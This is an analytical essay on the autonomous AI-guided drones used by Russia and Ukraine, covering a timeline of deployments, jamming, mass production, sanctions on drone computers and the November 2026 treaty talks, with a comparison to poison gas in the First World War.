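Both sides added autonomy gradually. Bondar's *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms* cites Ukrainian claims from December 2024 that Russia had begun fitting AI to its Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed long-range attack drones. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* relays a Wall Street Journal report on three Ukrainian drones that coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves. Charter 97's *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026) describes drones that finish an attack without an operator. In the summer of 2026, sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* reported that Ukrainian interceptor drones had begun bringing down AI-equipped Molniyas. Gwara Media (2026), a Kharkiv newsroom, reports that V2U drones attacked the city's petrol stations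 in May.

| Date | Side | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Ukraine | Ten quadcopters reportedly kill soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human approval | Small Wars Journal |
| December 2024 | Russia | Ukrainian military sources report AI on Shahed drones | Bondar |
| May 2025 | Russia | Seven V2Us reportedly leave their route and attack vehicles and civilians | Bondar |
| June–July 2025 | Russia | Ukraine recovers V2Us that contain modems | Bondar |
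| Second half of 2025 | Ukraine | Three drones reportedly decide together when to strike | Firstpost |
| October–November 2025 | Russia | Ukraine recovers V2Us with no means of communication | Bondar |
| By January 2026 | Ukraine | Units use drones that complete the last stage of an attack alone | Charter 97 |
| May 2026 | Russia | V2Us attack petrol stations in Kharkiv | Gwara Media |
| May 2026 | Russia | Trials of autonomous drones begin in Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukraine | Meduza |
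| Late June 2026 | Russia | Ukraine shoots down AI-equipped Molniyas for the first time | sUAS News |
| 6 July 2026 | Russia | A Molniya kills three civilians in Zaporizhzhia | Kramer |
| By 30 July 2026 | Ukraine | Trial strikes in Crimea with a drone that selects its own targets | Kramer |

If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, Ukraine attacked without human approval more than a year before the first V2U that clearly had no operator. Otherwise, Russia was probably first, and its lead over the Crimean strikes, counting from October 2025, was at most nine months, or less if those strikes began well before Fedorov mentioned them.

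Russia has a clearer lead in how much it has used autonomous drones. It sent Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia in waves and used V2Us against a second large city, whereas the Ukrainian record consists of one reported experiment and an unknown number of trial strikes. Tolerance of civilian deaths might explain who went on to use the technology widely, but it cannot explain who tried it first unless the Chasiv Yar report is wrong.

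### What tolerance could have contributed

Russia appears to have tested an immature drone over an inhabited city and continued testing after it hit the wrong target. Indifference to civilians could have saved Russia time by allowing both.

Attacking Zaporizhzhia probably did not make testing much faster. If Kushnikov is right, the software learned its targets in virtual reality, so training did not require a real petrol station. Russia also has plenty of empty land where it could set up propane tanks as test targets. Zaporizhzhia had live air defences and real jamming, which are hard to reproduce on a test range, but so did the front line, where there were military targets to attack. Kramer reports that Russia's reasons for choosing its targets are unclear.

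Tolerance of misses matters more. Some of the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and the one that killed three people could not get around a building. An army that had to show its drones posed little risk to bystanders before using them in a city would have sent these to Zaporizhzhia later. Nobody outside Russia knows when the drones would have met that standard, so it is impossible to say how long the delay would have been.

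The case would be stronger if Ukraine had had an equally good drone ready and held it back to protect civilians. Some evidence hints that it did. The commander quoted by InternetUA spoke of taking great care to prevent civilian casualties, and the same article suggests that the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops could explain why the Chasiv Yar test was a one-off. But that explanation is the journalists' inference, and it doesn't separate concern for civilians from concern for Ukraine's own troops. Ukraine's drones may also not have been good enough. An officer in its drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed Russian tanks that human pilots could see (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*), which would be a reason to keep the pilots even without any concern for civilians.

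Differences among Russian drone makers also count against explaining Russia's autonomous drones by tolerance of civilian deaths alone. Kronshtadt, which makes large military drones, has promoted autonomous swarms since 2021. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that it had ever fielded one, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The maker of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, has added AI for the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one celebrated strike thought a person was still steering. Both companies supplied the same army in the same war as the builders of the Molniya and the V2U, so Moscow's attitude to civilian deaths, whatever it was, was not enough to give all of them a working autonomous weapon.

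### Jamming

Both armies jam satellite navigation and the radio links to pilots. An autonomous drone that navigates by camera, as the Molniya did, needs neither. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched camera images to stored scenes in the 1980s. Now a cheap computer can do this and look for targets as well.

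Jamming is a better explanation than indifference to civilians for why the V2U no longer has a modem. Bondar lists jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy attrition as the pressures behind Russia's shift to autonomy.

Both sides face jamming, so it cannot by itself explain why one moved further, but they may not have faced it equally. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare expert who advises President Zelenskyy, told an interviewer that satellite navigation would "sooner or later" become impossible over Russia, as it already was over Ukraine. Gwara Media reports that he concluded Ukraine will then have to find a new way to guide its own long-range strikes. If he is right, Russian drones flying deep into Ukraine met severe jamming before Ukrainian drones flying into Russia did. Russia would then have needed this kind of autonomy sooner, even if it cared as much about civilians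 as Ukraine did.

Other ways to counter jamming keep a person in control. Both sides use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable carrying the pilot's commands. The cable adds weight and reduces endurance and payload, so it is poorly suited to a cheap drone meant to carry a useful warhead 40 kilometres or more. At these ranges, an army facing heavy jamming has fewer ways to keep a pilot in control, so its tolerance for unsupervised attacks matters more than it does close to the front.

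### Shortage of soldiers

Autonomous drones could also reduce the number of operators an army needs and the danger they face. One operator could launch several drones at once, from farther away, and would need less skill than a pilot who steers each one by hand. Pilots have become prime targets, and Russia's Rubicon centre, an elite drone unit, prioritises hunting Ukrainian ones.

The shortage of soldiers should have pushed Ukraine harder than Russia. Euromaidan Press describes Ukraine as running out of soldiers, while Russia's recruitment was only beginning to fall behind its losses. Fedorov's strategy was to replace people at the front with machines. The shortage is consistent with Ukraine's early experiment and its minister's eagerness for more, but it makes Russia's wider use harder to explain, so something else must have helped Russia or slowed Ukraine.

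### From a garage to mass production

Volunteers and civilian engineers built the first Molniya drones in small workshops, in close contact with front-line units, and reports of their use in battle began in May 2024. The government then paid for larger production and put a company, Sudoplatov, in charge of it. Bondar argues that Russia now innovates by letting outsiders experiment, waiting to see what works at the front, and then paying to mass-produce it.

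This suited the Molniya well because the drone was cheap and launched in large numbers. A basic one reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined version, the Molniya-2, and about 400 Lancets. Even before the Jetson modules appeared, mass-produced Molniyas had simple terminal guidance that could follow a high-contrast moving object once an operator had locked on to it. Adding a computer worth a few hundred dollars might double the price of a basic Molniya, but the drone would still cost far less than a Lancet, and Russia already had the factories and trained crews.

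Informal development can be a way of skipping controls, since volunteer workshops have no legal departments, but Ukraine has informal development too. At least 200 Ukrainian companies work on military AI, and Fedorov promoted a website where soldiers could choose and buy their own weapons. The two countries seem to differ more in how quickly they can expand successful designs. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia has greater resources and more centralised production, which let it expand its most effective technologies quickly.

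Russia also quickly expanded its use of fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls from launch to impact, so a willingness to let machines choose targets played no part in that expansion. If Russia can pull ahead in numbers with a piloted drone, it could probably have done so with an autonomous one for the same reasons.

Domestic politics may have slowed Ukraine down. Fedorov's plans set him against generals and established arms suppliers, and he blamed contractors' lobbying for his dismissal, though analysts also pointed to political rivalry. Kramer reports that Fedorov thinks the dismissal could slow the overhaul of military planning and procurement but not stop it. As Fedorov described them, none of these disputes was about civilian safety.

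### Targets that stand still

A petrol station is much easier for a drone to find than a soldier or a truck near the front. It does not move, its location is on maps, and its propane tanks have a standard shape that their owners have little reason to camouflage. Drone developers told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes unreliable when a target fills only a few pixels, and that a change such as snowfall can confuse a system without suitable training. Militaries also disguise likely targets. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, the Russians repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them to make them harder to recognise.

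As in the earlier detector example, Russia could use a crude system sooner because it chose easily recognised objects as targets instead of vehicles.

Tolerance of civilian harm did help here, because it gave Russia more easy targets to practise on, such as civilian petrol stations. But many military targets also stand still, including parked aircraft, ammunition stores and the recruitment centres on Russia's own list. Beskrestnov gives a warehouse as an example of a target that such a drone can be told to attack. Whether a strike on a warehouse endangers bystanders depends mostly on what surrounds it, so a careful army could start with an isolated depot and lose little time.

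### Can a careful actor move as early by choosing the place?

Ukraine's tests suggest that restricting a drone to a set area can make up for crude target recognition, at least for a first use. If nearly everything in the area is a lawful target, a drone that attacks whatever it finds there needs little discrimination, because its user did most of the selecting by drawing the boundary before launch. Chasiv Yar was a battlefield in mid-2024, so a crude detector was more likely to find soldiers there than in a functioning city. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, this method let Ukraine field autonomous drones first.

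Ukraine may not have chosen either place to protect civilians. It may have chosen Chasiv Yar because the enemy was there, and Crimea for its important military targets. Crimea also has a large civilian population, so strikes there would be careful only if Ukraine confined them to particular sites, and Fedorov did not say whether it did. The absence of reported deaths is only weak reassurance, because independent reporting from occupied territory is difficult.

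A drone may also cross its boundary without anyone noticing, since it must estimate its own position when it has no satellite signal and no pilot. Even a perfect boundary around a battlefield does not spare wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law of war protects, so "Everything will be dead" is a poor standard. Friendly troops also need protection, which requires careful planning or keeping them out of the area.

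Limiting where autonomous drones may attack therefore lets a careful actor first test them in combat early, and it may be enough for continued use against isolated bases or ships. It does not allow that actor to send drones to look for targets in towns. The careful actor will still be late if the military value of autonomy lies mainly in attacks in towns, but the delay could be small if the value lies in striking bases, depots and vehicles where few civilians live.

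Russia could have accepted the same limit and flown its first autonomous drones at the same front line, without risking many civilians. That makes it less likely that Russia had to attack Zaporizhzhia to move quickly.

### Is Russia really ahead?

Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in September 2026 that Russia had outperformed Ukraine in using AI-powered drones, although Ukraine had started using AI to search for targets earlier and had its own prototypes. According to Gwara Media, he thinks the decisive step was putting AI on Russia's cheapest drone and using it along the entire front. Given his position, he has no obvious reason to flatter Russia, though he may want to alarm his own government into spending more.

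Others think Ukraine is ahead. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine had an advantage because its battle-management system, Delta, brings data together in a form AI can learn from. Russia was trying to build something similar but was behind. Merlin Hipp thought Ukraine's army was closer than any other to truly autonomous warfare, though his German company works with Ukraine, so he has a commercial interest in saying so. The Euromaidan Press article also concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, but the evidence from Zaporizhzhia has made that hard to maintain.

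Bondar's assessment has changed. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interview from before the 2026 study, she said that full autonomy was still far from use at the front and that "Ukraine is still more advanced". By April 2026 she considered the V2U a new kind of threat.

These judgements are partly about different things. Stepanenko is talking about data that could lead to better software, while Beskrestnov is talking about how many drones already fly with AI on board. Ukraine could be ahead in data but behind in deployment. As reported, Beskrestnov attributes Russia's lead to how quickly it scaled up a cheap drone, and does not mention indifference to civilians. Bondar and Mande at CSIS did call Russia "unburdened" by Western ethical limits. But in a more detailed study of her own, Bondar credits an approach that "rewards simplicity,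 speed, and scale", which a more careful country could also adopt.

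## How long does a lead in autonomous drones last?

If one army gets ahead in AI-guided drones, its rival will probably catch up before long. In three earlier drone contests of this war, the other side had its own version within two to about eighteen months. A review of three and a half years of fighting by the Modern War Institute at West Point found that each innovation gave a shorter advantage than the one before. An army can stay ahead longer by building more drones, training more crews and collecting more combat data, none of which requires tolerating civilian deaths.

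### Three leads and their dates

Armies rarely announce new weapons, so most of these dates mark when outsiders first noticed something. The true intervals may be shorter or longer.

According to Euromaidan Press' mid-2025 article *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Russia began fielding fibre-optic drones in 2024 to get round jamming. It later used them to retake most of the land that Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. By the time of the article, Ukrainian crews often preferred fibre-optic drones to AI-guided ones, so Ukraine took at most about 18 months to copy the idea, or less than a year counting from the Kursk fighting.

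The first effective counter is harder to date because armies adopted countermeasures piecemeal. Defenders have to shoot the drone down, cut its cable or hang nets over the roads where it attacks. Russia had lost its monopoly on cable guidance by September 2025 but was still finding new uses for it. That month, the Institute for the Study of War noted the first footage of cable-guided Molniya-2 drones striking targets.

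**Terminal guidance.** Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, says Ukraine was the first to use AI-guided drones on a large scale, in March 2024. Interest had collapsed by June because another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, crews set them up badly, and the drones missed. Ukraine's lead therefore faded within three months without any Russian countermeasure. Soldiers who had paid for poor upgrades were reluctant to pay again, so fielding the technology too early probably slowed its adoption.

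Russia had something similar at about the same time. Reports of the Molniya in combat began in May 2024, and Bondar cites a Russian article from that October about its AI. These dates put Russia two to seven months behind Ukraine. In 2025, however, Sakharchuk still described Russia as only preparing to use guidance widely. He sells guidance systems, so he may want to stress Ukraine's lead. Both armies needed an answer to jamming, so Russia may have developed its version independently.

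The early systems also had trouble with ordinary terrain. Heorhii Volkov, a Ukrainian drone commander, told Euromaidan Press that trees confused the software, that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle, and that it worked best when the target was already on fire. By August 2026 the technology had improved considerably. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance disrupting Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front.

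Yemen's Houthi rebels first used the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, against Saudi Arabia in 2019, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022. By early 2024, about 16 months later, Ukraine was hitting Russian oil refineries with long-range drones of its own design.

Ukraine shot at Shaheds with guns and missiles from the start, but took longer to develop a cheap counter, the interceptor drone. It is unclear exactly when interceptors became effective against Shaheds, but Russia's reactions give some indication. In autumn 2024, Ukrainian forces noticed Russian reconnaissance drones with receivers that picked up an interceptor's radio signal and made the drone evade automatically. By about September 2025, Russia was also fitting cameras for spotting interceptors to the Gerbera, a cheaper relative of the Shahed.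 Interceptors were therefore a problem for Russian reconnaissance drones about two years after the first Shahed attacks, and probably for Shahed-type drones within three years.

| Innovation | First substantial use | First effective counter | Rival's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic control | Russia, 2024 | Physical defences, introduced gradually; no clear date | Ukraine, by mid-2025 (at most about 18 months) |
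| Terminal guidance | Ukraine, March 2024 | No clear date; Ukrainian interest fell by June 2024 (3 months) because of poor quality | Russia, between May and October 2024 (2–7 months; disputed) |
| Long-range attack drones | Russia, September 2022 | Interceptor drones, probably by September 2025 (at most about 36 months) | Ukraine, early 2024 (about 16 months) |

An advantage can persist after a counter appears. *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (The Strategist, 2025) reports that Russia launched 805 Shaheds and decoys on 7 September 2025, in what was then its largest drone attack. Even if interceptors stop most of the drones in a raid that size, dozens may still get through.

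### How a lead disappears

An army that uses a new drone soon gives its enemy a sample. Ukrainian specialists learned how the V2U works by taking captured ones apart. If the software is unencrypted, as it was on the drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia, the captor may also get a working copy of the recognition model. A physical example helps a manufacturer a great deal. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service believes Russia's Garpiya A1 drone is very likely a reverse-engineered Shahed, apparently built to save money.

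The copier then needs parts, most of which anyone can buy. The head of AI at Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology accelerator, estimated that simple AI targeting costs about $150 per drone. Object-detection programs such as YOLOv5 are free to download.

The defender looks for a cheap way to counter the new weapon. It may hang a net, repaint a vehicle, or program its drones to swerve when an interceptor approaches, so that an interceptor whose software was trained on the old flight paths misses. The Cipher Brief reports that Russia spots Ukrainian innovations and deploys countermeasures at scale before Ukraine can mass-produce the innovations.

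Enemy defences limit what an army can gain by fielding a drone early. Suppose an army needs eight months to equip the whole front with a new drone, and its enemy needs six months from the first sighting to deploy a defence. The defence is ready two months before the drone is fully deployed. If the army skips some tests and starts three months sooner, the enemy also sees the drone and deploys its defence three months sooner, so the army gets no extra time to use the drone unopposed.

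An attacker can avoid this by building thousands of drones in secret and releasing them together, although it then gives up the combat experience that early use would have brought. It can also use a short lead to make gains that outlast the lead. Piloted fibre-optic drones were only part of Russia's campaign in Kursk, but they helped it retake ground that it still held after Ukraine had them too.

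### Data, factories and crews

An army's data is harder to copy than its drones. A recognition model is trained on images of targets and becomes less accurate when the enemy changes its camouflage, vehicles or tactics. Engineers then have to collect new footage, label it, retrain the model, test it and install it on the drones. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that automates much of this cycle and accepts only footage from the customer's own aircraft. A rival that copies a model from a wreck does not get the footage needed to update it.

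Ukraine has organised itself around this work. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that software in the Delta battle-management system spots about 70% of enemy equipment in drone video, in about 2.2 seconds. Ukraine also shares its data with Western partners in return for help.

Full autonomy can leave engineers with less data. A drone with terminal guidance sends video to its pilot until the last part of the attack, and engineers can learn from the pilot's choice of target what the software should have recognised. A V2U without a modem sends nothing back, so its makers find it harder to correct its mistakes. An army that keeps people involved may therefore improve its software faster, which weakens the argument that early use of fully autonomous weapons leads to ever better ones.

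Developers can partly work around the problem. Russia has a reconnaissance version of the V2U that lands by parachute, so it can bring back recordings. Twist Robotics trains its models in a realistic simulator before adjusting them on real drones. Both methods reduce the need for a live link, but neither shows what happened in a particular attack if the drone didn't return.

Mass production also helps an army stay ahead. Military Times (2025) reports that Russia made 2.5 times as many drones in 2024 as in 2023, and that its output of long-range drones then grew fivefold in less than a year. CSIS argues that the advantage increasingly goes to whoever can keep improving a weapon after it enters combat, even if the first version was mediocre. That requires factories that can change a design without stopping production, which a rival cannot get by studying a downed drone.

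A lead in drones also depends on trained operators. Russia set up Rubicon in August 2024 as both a combat unit and a training centre. Its operators go to a sector of the front, open a local drone school and teach new tactics, and Bondar reports that Ukrainian units noticed abrupt improvements in Russian drone use. In September 2025, however, a Ukrainian brigade in the Kharkiv area told reporters that Russian forces there still relied mainly on radio-controlled drones because they had too few operators trained to fly fibre-optic ones.

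Autonomy could make this kind of lead less durable. A source in Russia's defence industry claimed that AI that helps one operator handle several drones would shorten training by one or two months. If software takes over more of the flying, a country with poorly trained crews can catch up more easily.

### Does removing the radio link make a lead last longer?

Russia and Ukraine both adapted civilian drones for combat in 2022, and they quickly turned to jamming as a defense, deploying electronic warfare systems against the drones by 2023. One jammer can disrupt many radio-controlled drones at once. Against autonomous drones, the defender has to find each one by sight, sound or radar and then hit it, which usually takes more effort per drone. Detectors that rely on radio signals may miss them.

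Autonomous drones will therefore probably go longer than radio-controlled ones did before meeting a serious counter. But nets, guns and interceptors already exist, and they work whether or not a drone has a pilot. Ukrainian interceptors were bringing down AI-equipped Molniyas within about two months of the first trials in Zaporizhzhia, although nobody has published the share that got through.

Software that chooses targets also gives the defender something new to attack. A recognition model may mistake a decoy for a real target when a pilot would not, and the attacker may not find out until it recovers some footage. The defender can use autonomy as well. Some Russian drones evade interceptors by detecting the interceptors' radio signals, so an interceptor that steers itself through the final approach without transmitting would be harder to avoid. Ukraine already puts terminal guidance on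 the interceptors it sends after jet-powered attack drones. An army that is careful about collateral damage has fewer reasons to hesitate over autonomous interceptors, since their targets are uncrewed aircraft.

A technique can remain useful after one side loses its lead in it. Like autonomous drones, fibre-optic drones escaped jamming, and they were still widely used after Russia was no longer the only side that had them. The same will probably happen with autonomous drones. Even if Russia was first to use them, Ukraine's trial strikes in Crimea followed within months.

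### Why sanctions have not stopped the computers

Governments outside the war can also try to cut a lead short, and Western countries have done so by restricting exports to Russia. Bondar measured how well this worked with a public database from Ukrainian military intelligence, which by January 2026 listed more than 5,350 electronic components recovered from Russian weapons. She kept only those found in drones and relevant to onboard AI, which left 705:

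| Type of component | Number | Share from companies based in the United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |
| All | 705 | about 56% |

Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. The database records where a manufacturer has its headquarters, which may not be where Russia bought the part. It also includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so some of the 705 parts may not have been running it. In clearer cases, Ukraine recovered Nvidia Jetson Orin kits from a V2U and a Shahed-136, and an older Jetson from a Russian reconnaissance drone.

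These computers reach Russia mostly through resale. After 2022, direct exports from Western countries fell sharply while shipments from China and Hong Kong grew, often with further stops along the way. India has not joined the sanctions, so Indian law lets companies sell restricted electronics to Russia. Reports in 2024 named India as Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China. Its exports included servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of which passed through drug manufacturers. The United States has since sanctioned some Indian companies for this trade.

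The number of computer modules involved is small enough to hide in ordinary commerce. If each of the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2s that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025 had carried a $300 module, the modules would have cost $660,000 that month, or about $8 million a year at that rate. The $300 price is an assumption, and Russia is known to have used far fewer modules than this. Businesses around the world buy the same modules for robots and cameras, and a seller cannot easily tell which customers will resell them.

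Sanctions have still had some effect. They helped push Kronshtadt, a maker of large, complicated drones, towards bankruptcy. The Molniya's builders chose common civilian parts and simple materials partly to avoid such trouble. Export controls therefore seem to hinder expensive, specialised weapons more than cheap drones with a small computer on board.

The sanctions are also weak evidence about the consequences of using drones recklessly. Western governments imposed them because Russia annexed Crimea and later invaded the rest of Ukraine. Russia would have faced much the same restrictions even if its army had taken great care to spare civilians in its drone attacks.

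### The treaty talks of November 2026

A treaty could in principle penalize recklessness. Before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week, but according to JURIST that count includes states that were merely open to the idea. The convention also needs the consent of all 128 parties.

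That rule lets one country weaken a draft, as the final night shows. At about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases had gone, reportedly because Russia objected, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the same result. The UN's head of disarmament called the agreement a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year.

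The major powers did not split neatly into careful and reckless ones. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting, gives the fullest account of the other positions.

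| Country | Position at the conference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against negotiations; says the existing law of war already covers these weapons | JURIST, Løvold |
| United States | For voluntary norms and against a binding treaty now, but looked for a text that all could accept | JURIST, Bot Mutiny |
| Israel | Against binding rules | The Straits Times |
| China | Supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one | Bot Mutiny |
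| Ukraine | Supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one | Bot Mutiny |
| Britain, France, Germany | Preferred a non-binding agreement, though the same report lists European and NATO states as open to a protocol | Bot Mutiny |

China may have risked little by taking this position, since it could expect Russia to block a treaty anyway. But the position fits China's earlier statements. Bondar notes that China has repeatedly called for limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials have argued for minimal restrictions.

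### Would a treaty bind only careful countries?

A common objection to a treaty is that careful countries would obey it while reckless ones would refuse to join or would cheat, so the careful would give up useful weapons for nothing. Recent events give this view some support. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. Russia's behaviour in Geneva gives little reason to expect it to accept limits on autonomous weapons, and its draft AI law exempts defence. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because one software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't.

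The best reply is that a well-written treaty would ban little that careful countries haven't already given up. The United States already requires testing of its autonomous weapons and limits on how long and over what area they operate. Under the Red Cross's proposals, a country that joined could keep weapons that target tanks or radars, as well as interceptors that shoot down drones. It would lose mainly weapons that target people or whose effects it cannot predict. If those weapons give only a short lead, as this war suggests, a careful country risks less by giving them up than the objection implies.

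A treaty could also affect countries that stay outside it. Russia depends on foreign companies for its drone computers, and many of them arrive through China. If China joined a treaty that forbade supplying parts for banned weapons, it would have a legal reason to police resellers, which Western sanctions have not given it. It is doubtful that China would enforce such a rule against a partner. The chemical weapons treaties did not end the use of those weapons, but they gave other states an agreed rule for punishing it.

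This reply is weaker for a country under attack. If a banned weapon gave Russia even a six-month advantage, Ukraine could lose a city before diplomatic penalties took effect. Ukraine was still reported to be among the states willing to accept a protocol. A treaty could ease the problem by letting a party suspend its obligations towards an enemy that uses banned weapons, but civilians would then lose protection when they most need it.

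For now, the CCW's consensus rule lets Russia block any treaty it rejects, so the convention is more likely to produce no binding rules than rules that bind only careful states. The objection applies more directly to Løvold's recommendation to pursue binding rules outside the CCW. Willing states could then write strict rules without a Russian veto, but Russia would have no obligation to follow them.

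## Why did using poison gas first bring no lasting advantage?

The war in Ukraine is too recent to show how a contest in hard-to-control weapons ends, but poison gas has more than a century of history. Germany was the first country to use it successfully on a large scale, in April 1915, when it released a cloud that drifted with the wind. British troops had simple masks within weeks, and Britain used gas itself five months later. Germany kept introducing new gases before its enemies did but still lost the war.

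Gas did help some later users, including the governments of Iraq and Syria, but mostly against people who had no masks.

### Ypres, April 1915

By the end of 1914 the armies on the Western Front had dug in, and neither side could break through. The German chemist Fritz Haber suggested using chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., 2017) describes how the German army tried to test it on a range in January 1915, found it too dangerous, and decided to test it in battle instead. In early April a small trial cloud near the front injured Haber.

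The attack needed wind from the right direction, and the Germans called off seven attempts before they got it on 22 April. That afternoon they released about 150 tons of chlorine along six kilometres of front near the Belgian town of Ypres. Two divisions of French and Algerian troops collapsed and left a gap four miles wide, according to *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (Weekly, 1988).

The Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and at least 50 guns, and held the captured ground for two and a half years, but they had too few reserves nearby to advance further. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, had seen the attack mainly as a diversion to hide the transfer of troops to the east. Otto Lummitsch, an officer on the staff of the gas units, later wrote that the high command had doubted whether gas would work. Those doubts were reasonable, since nobody had tried it on this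 scale. Skipping the tests got gas to the front sooner, but left the army without evidence that might have persuaded its commanders to prepare for a breakthrough.

The surprise soon wore off. On 24 April, Canadian troops with improvised protection held most of their line against another gas cloud, and four more gas attacks in May failed to drive the Allies from Ypres. The pads that British soldiers received in May gave only limited protection against chlorine, so Harold Hartley, a British gas officer, was overstating it when he later claimed that his side had protection within three weeks. In June the army issued 2.5 million hoods that worked much better than the pads.

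### Loos, September 1915

Germany's enemies copied the weapon despite the outrage over it. Rudolf Binding, a German officer, expected this, writing in his diary two days after the attack that "the entire world will rage about it first and then imitate us". General Ferdinand Foch decided within hours of the attack that France should also use gas, and the British cabinet reached the same conclusion after several meetings.

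Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army, had the more practical worry that the prevailing wind on the Western Front blew from the west, towards the German lines. Gas clouds therefore suited Germany's enemies better than Germany, which had introduced them. Of roughly 220 gas-cloud attacks in the whole war, Britain carried out 150 and Germany only 50.

Britain's first gas attack, with chlorine at Loos in northern France on 25 September 1915, went badly. The air was almost still, but the gas officers could not postpone the attack because it was part of a joint offensive with the French. On the right, the gas helped two divisions advance. Elsewhere it drifted too slowly or hung around the British trenches, and leaking equipment added to the problem. Over the first three days, Britain's own gas injured or killed 2,639 of its soldiers, though only seven of them died. In 2017,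 the NotPetya malware similarly harmed companies in Russia, the country that Western governments blame for releasing it.

Blowback on this scale did not stop the British from using gas. Their own gas caused fewer than one in twenty of the 59,000 casualties they suffered in three weeks at Loos. General Douglas Haig had said beforehand that the attack should not go ahead without gas, because he would otherwise have to advance on a narrower front and lose more men. Afterwards the army fixed the leaking connections and continued its gas attacks. Russia also continued, even though the only casualties of its second gas attack were Russian.

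### Masks and mustard gas

Germany stayed ahead in introducing new gases throughout the war, according to the encyclopedia article 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. The lead over its enemies varied a great deal:

| Gas | First large German use | Allied protection | Allied use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | April 1915 | Effective British hoods in June 1915 (2 months) | Britain, September 1915 (5 months); France, February 1916 (10 months) |
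| Phosgene | December 1915 | Britain issued suitable masks beforehand | France, February 1916 (2 months) |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | Masks for eyes and lungs, but little for the skin before the war ended | France, during 1918 (accounts differ on the month); Britain, September 1918 (14 months) |

Mustard gas is the strongest evidence that being first matters. It burned skin through clothing, and its victims often noticed nothing for hours. The Germans waited until they had a huge stock and then fired over a million shells in ten days, so the Allies had no early warning from a small trial. Britain suffered about 20,000 gas casualties in the 27 months before mustard gas appeared and more than 160,000 in the 16 months after. General Henry Rawlinson complained to Winston Churchill, then the munitions minister, that his men's morale suffered because only the enemy had the gas.

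Yet Germany's monopoly of about a year had no evident effect on the course of battle, the Harvard biochemist Meselson (1990) concludes in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*. Gas caused casualties, mostly among men who stayed in one place, but it acted too slowly to stop soldiers advancing across open ground. Armies relied on machine guns and artillery for that.

Soldiers at the time considered gas useful. By the armistice it filled about half of the shells that German artillery fired, 35% of the French and 25% of the British. Even when masks worked, wearing them for hours exhausted the men and made it hard to see, talk or think. Artillery crews under a gas bombardment fired more slowly. But both sides could do this, so gas stayed useful long after it stopped favouring the country that introduced it.

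### How many people did it harm?

Estimates of deaths at Ypres alone differ fivefold. One chapter in Friedrich and colleagues puts the toll of the first attack at about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured. Another chapter traces the figure of 5,000 dead to Allied propaganda, although Weekly still repeated it in 1988.

Weekly gives nearly 1.3 million military gas casualties for the whole war. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018) gives one million, including 90,000 deaths. The encyclopedia gives 496,000, but it counts only France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the four countries with dependable records. Much of the difference comes from Russia, where the Carnegie Council puts the number at 425,000 but historians disagree.

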